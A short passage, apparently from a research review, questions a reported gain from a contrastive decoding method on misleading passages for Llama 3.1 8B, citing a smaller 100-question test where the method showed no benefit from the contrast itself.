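They report that this raises Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on misleading passages to 66.0%, higher than with no passage at all. But in their smaller test of 100 such questions, accuracy was 50% without a passage, 29% with ordinary decoding and 31% with the new method. The method also scored 31% with the contrast removed. The large gain is therefore uncertain, and the smaller test shows no benefit from the contrast itself.
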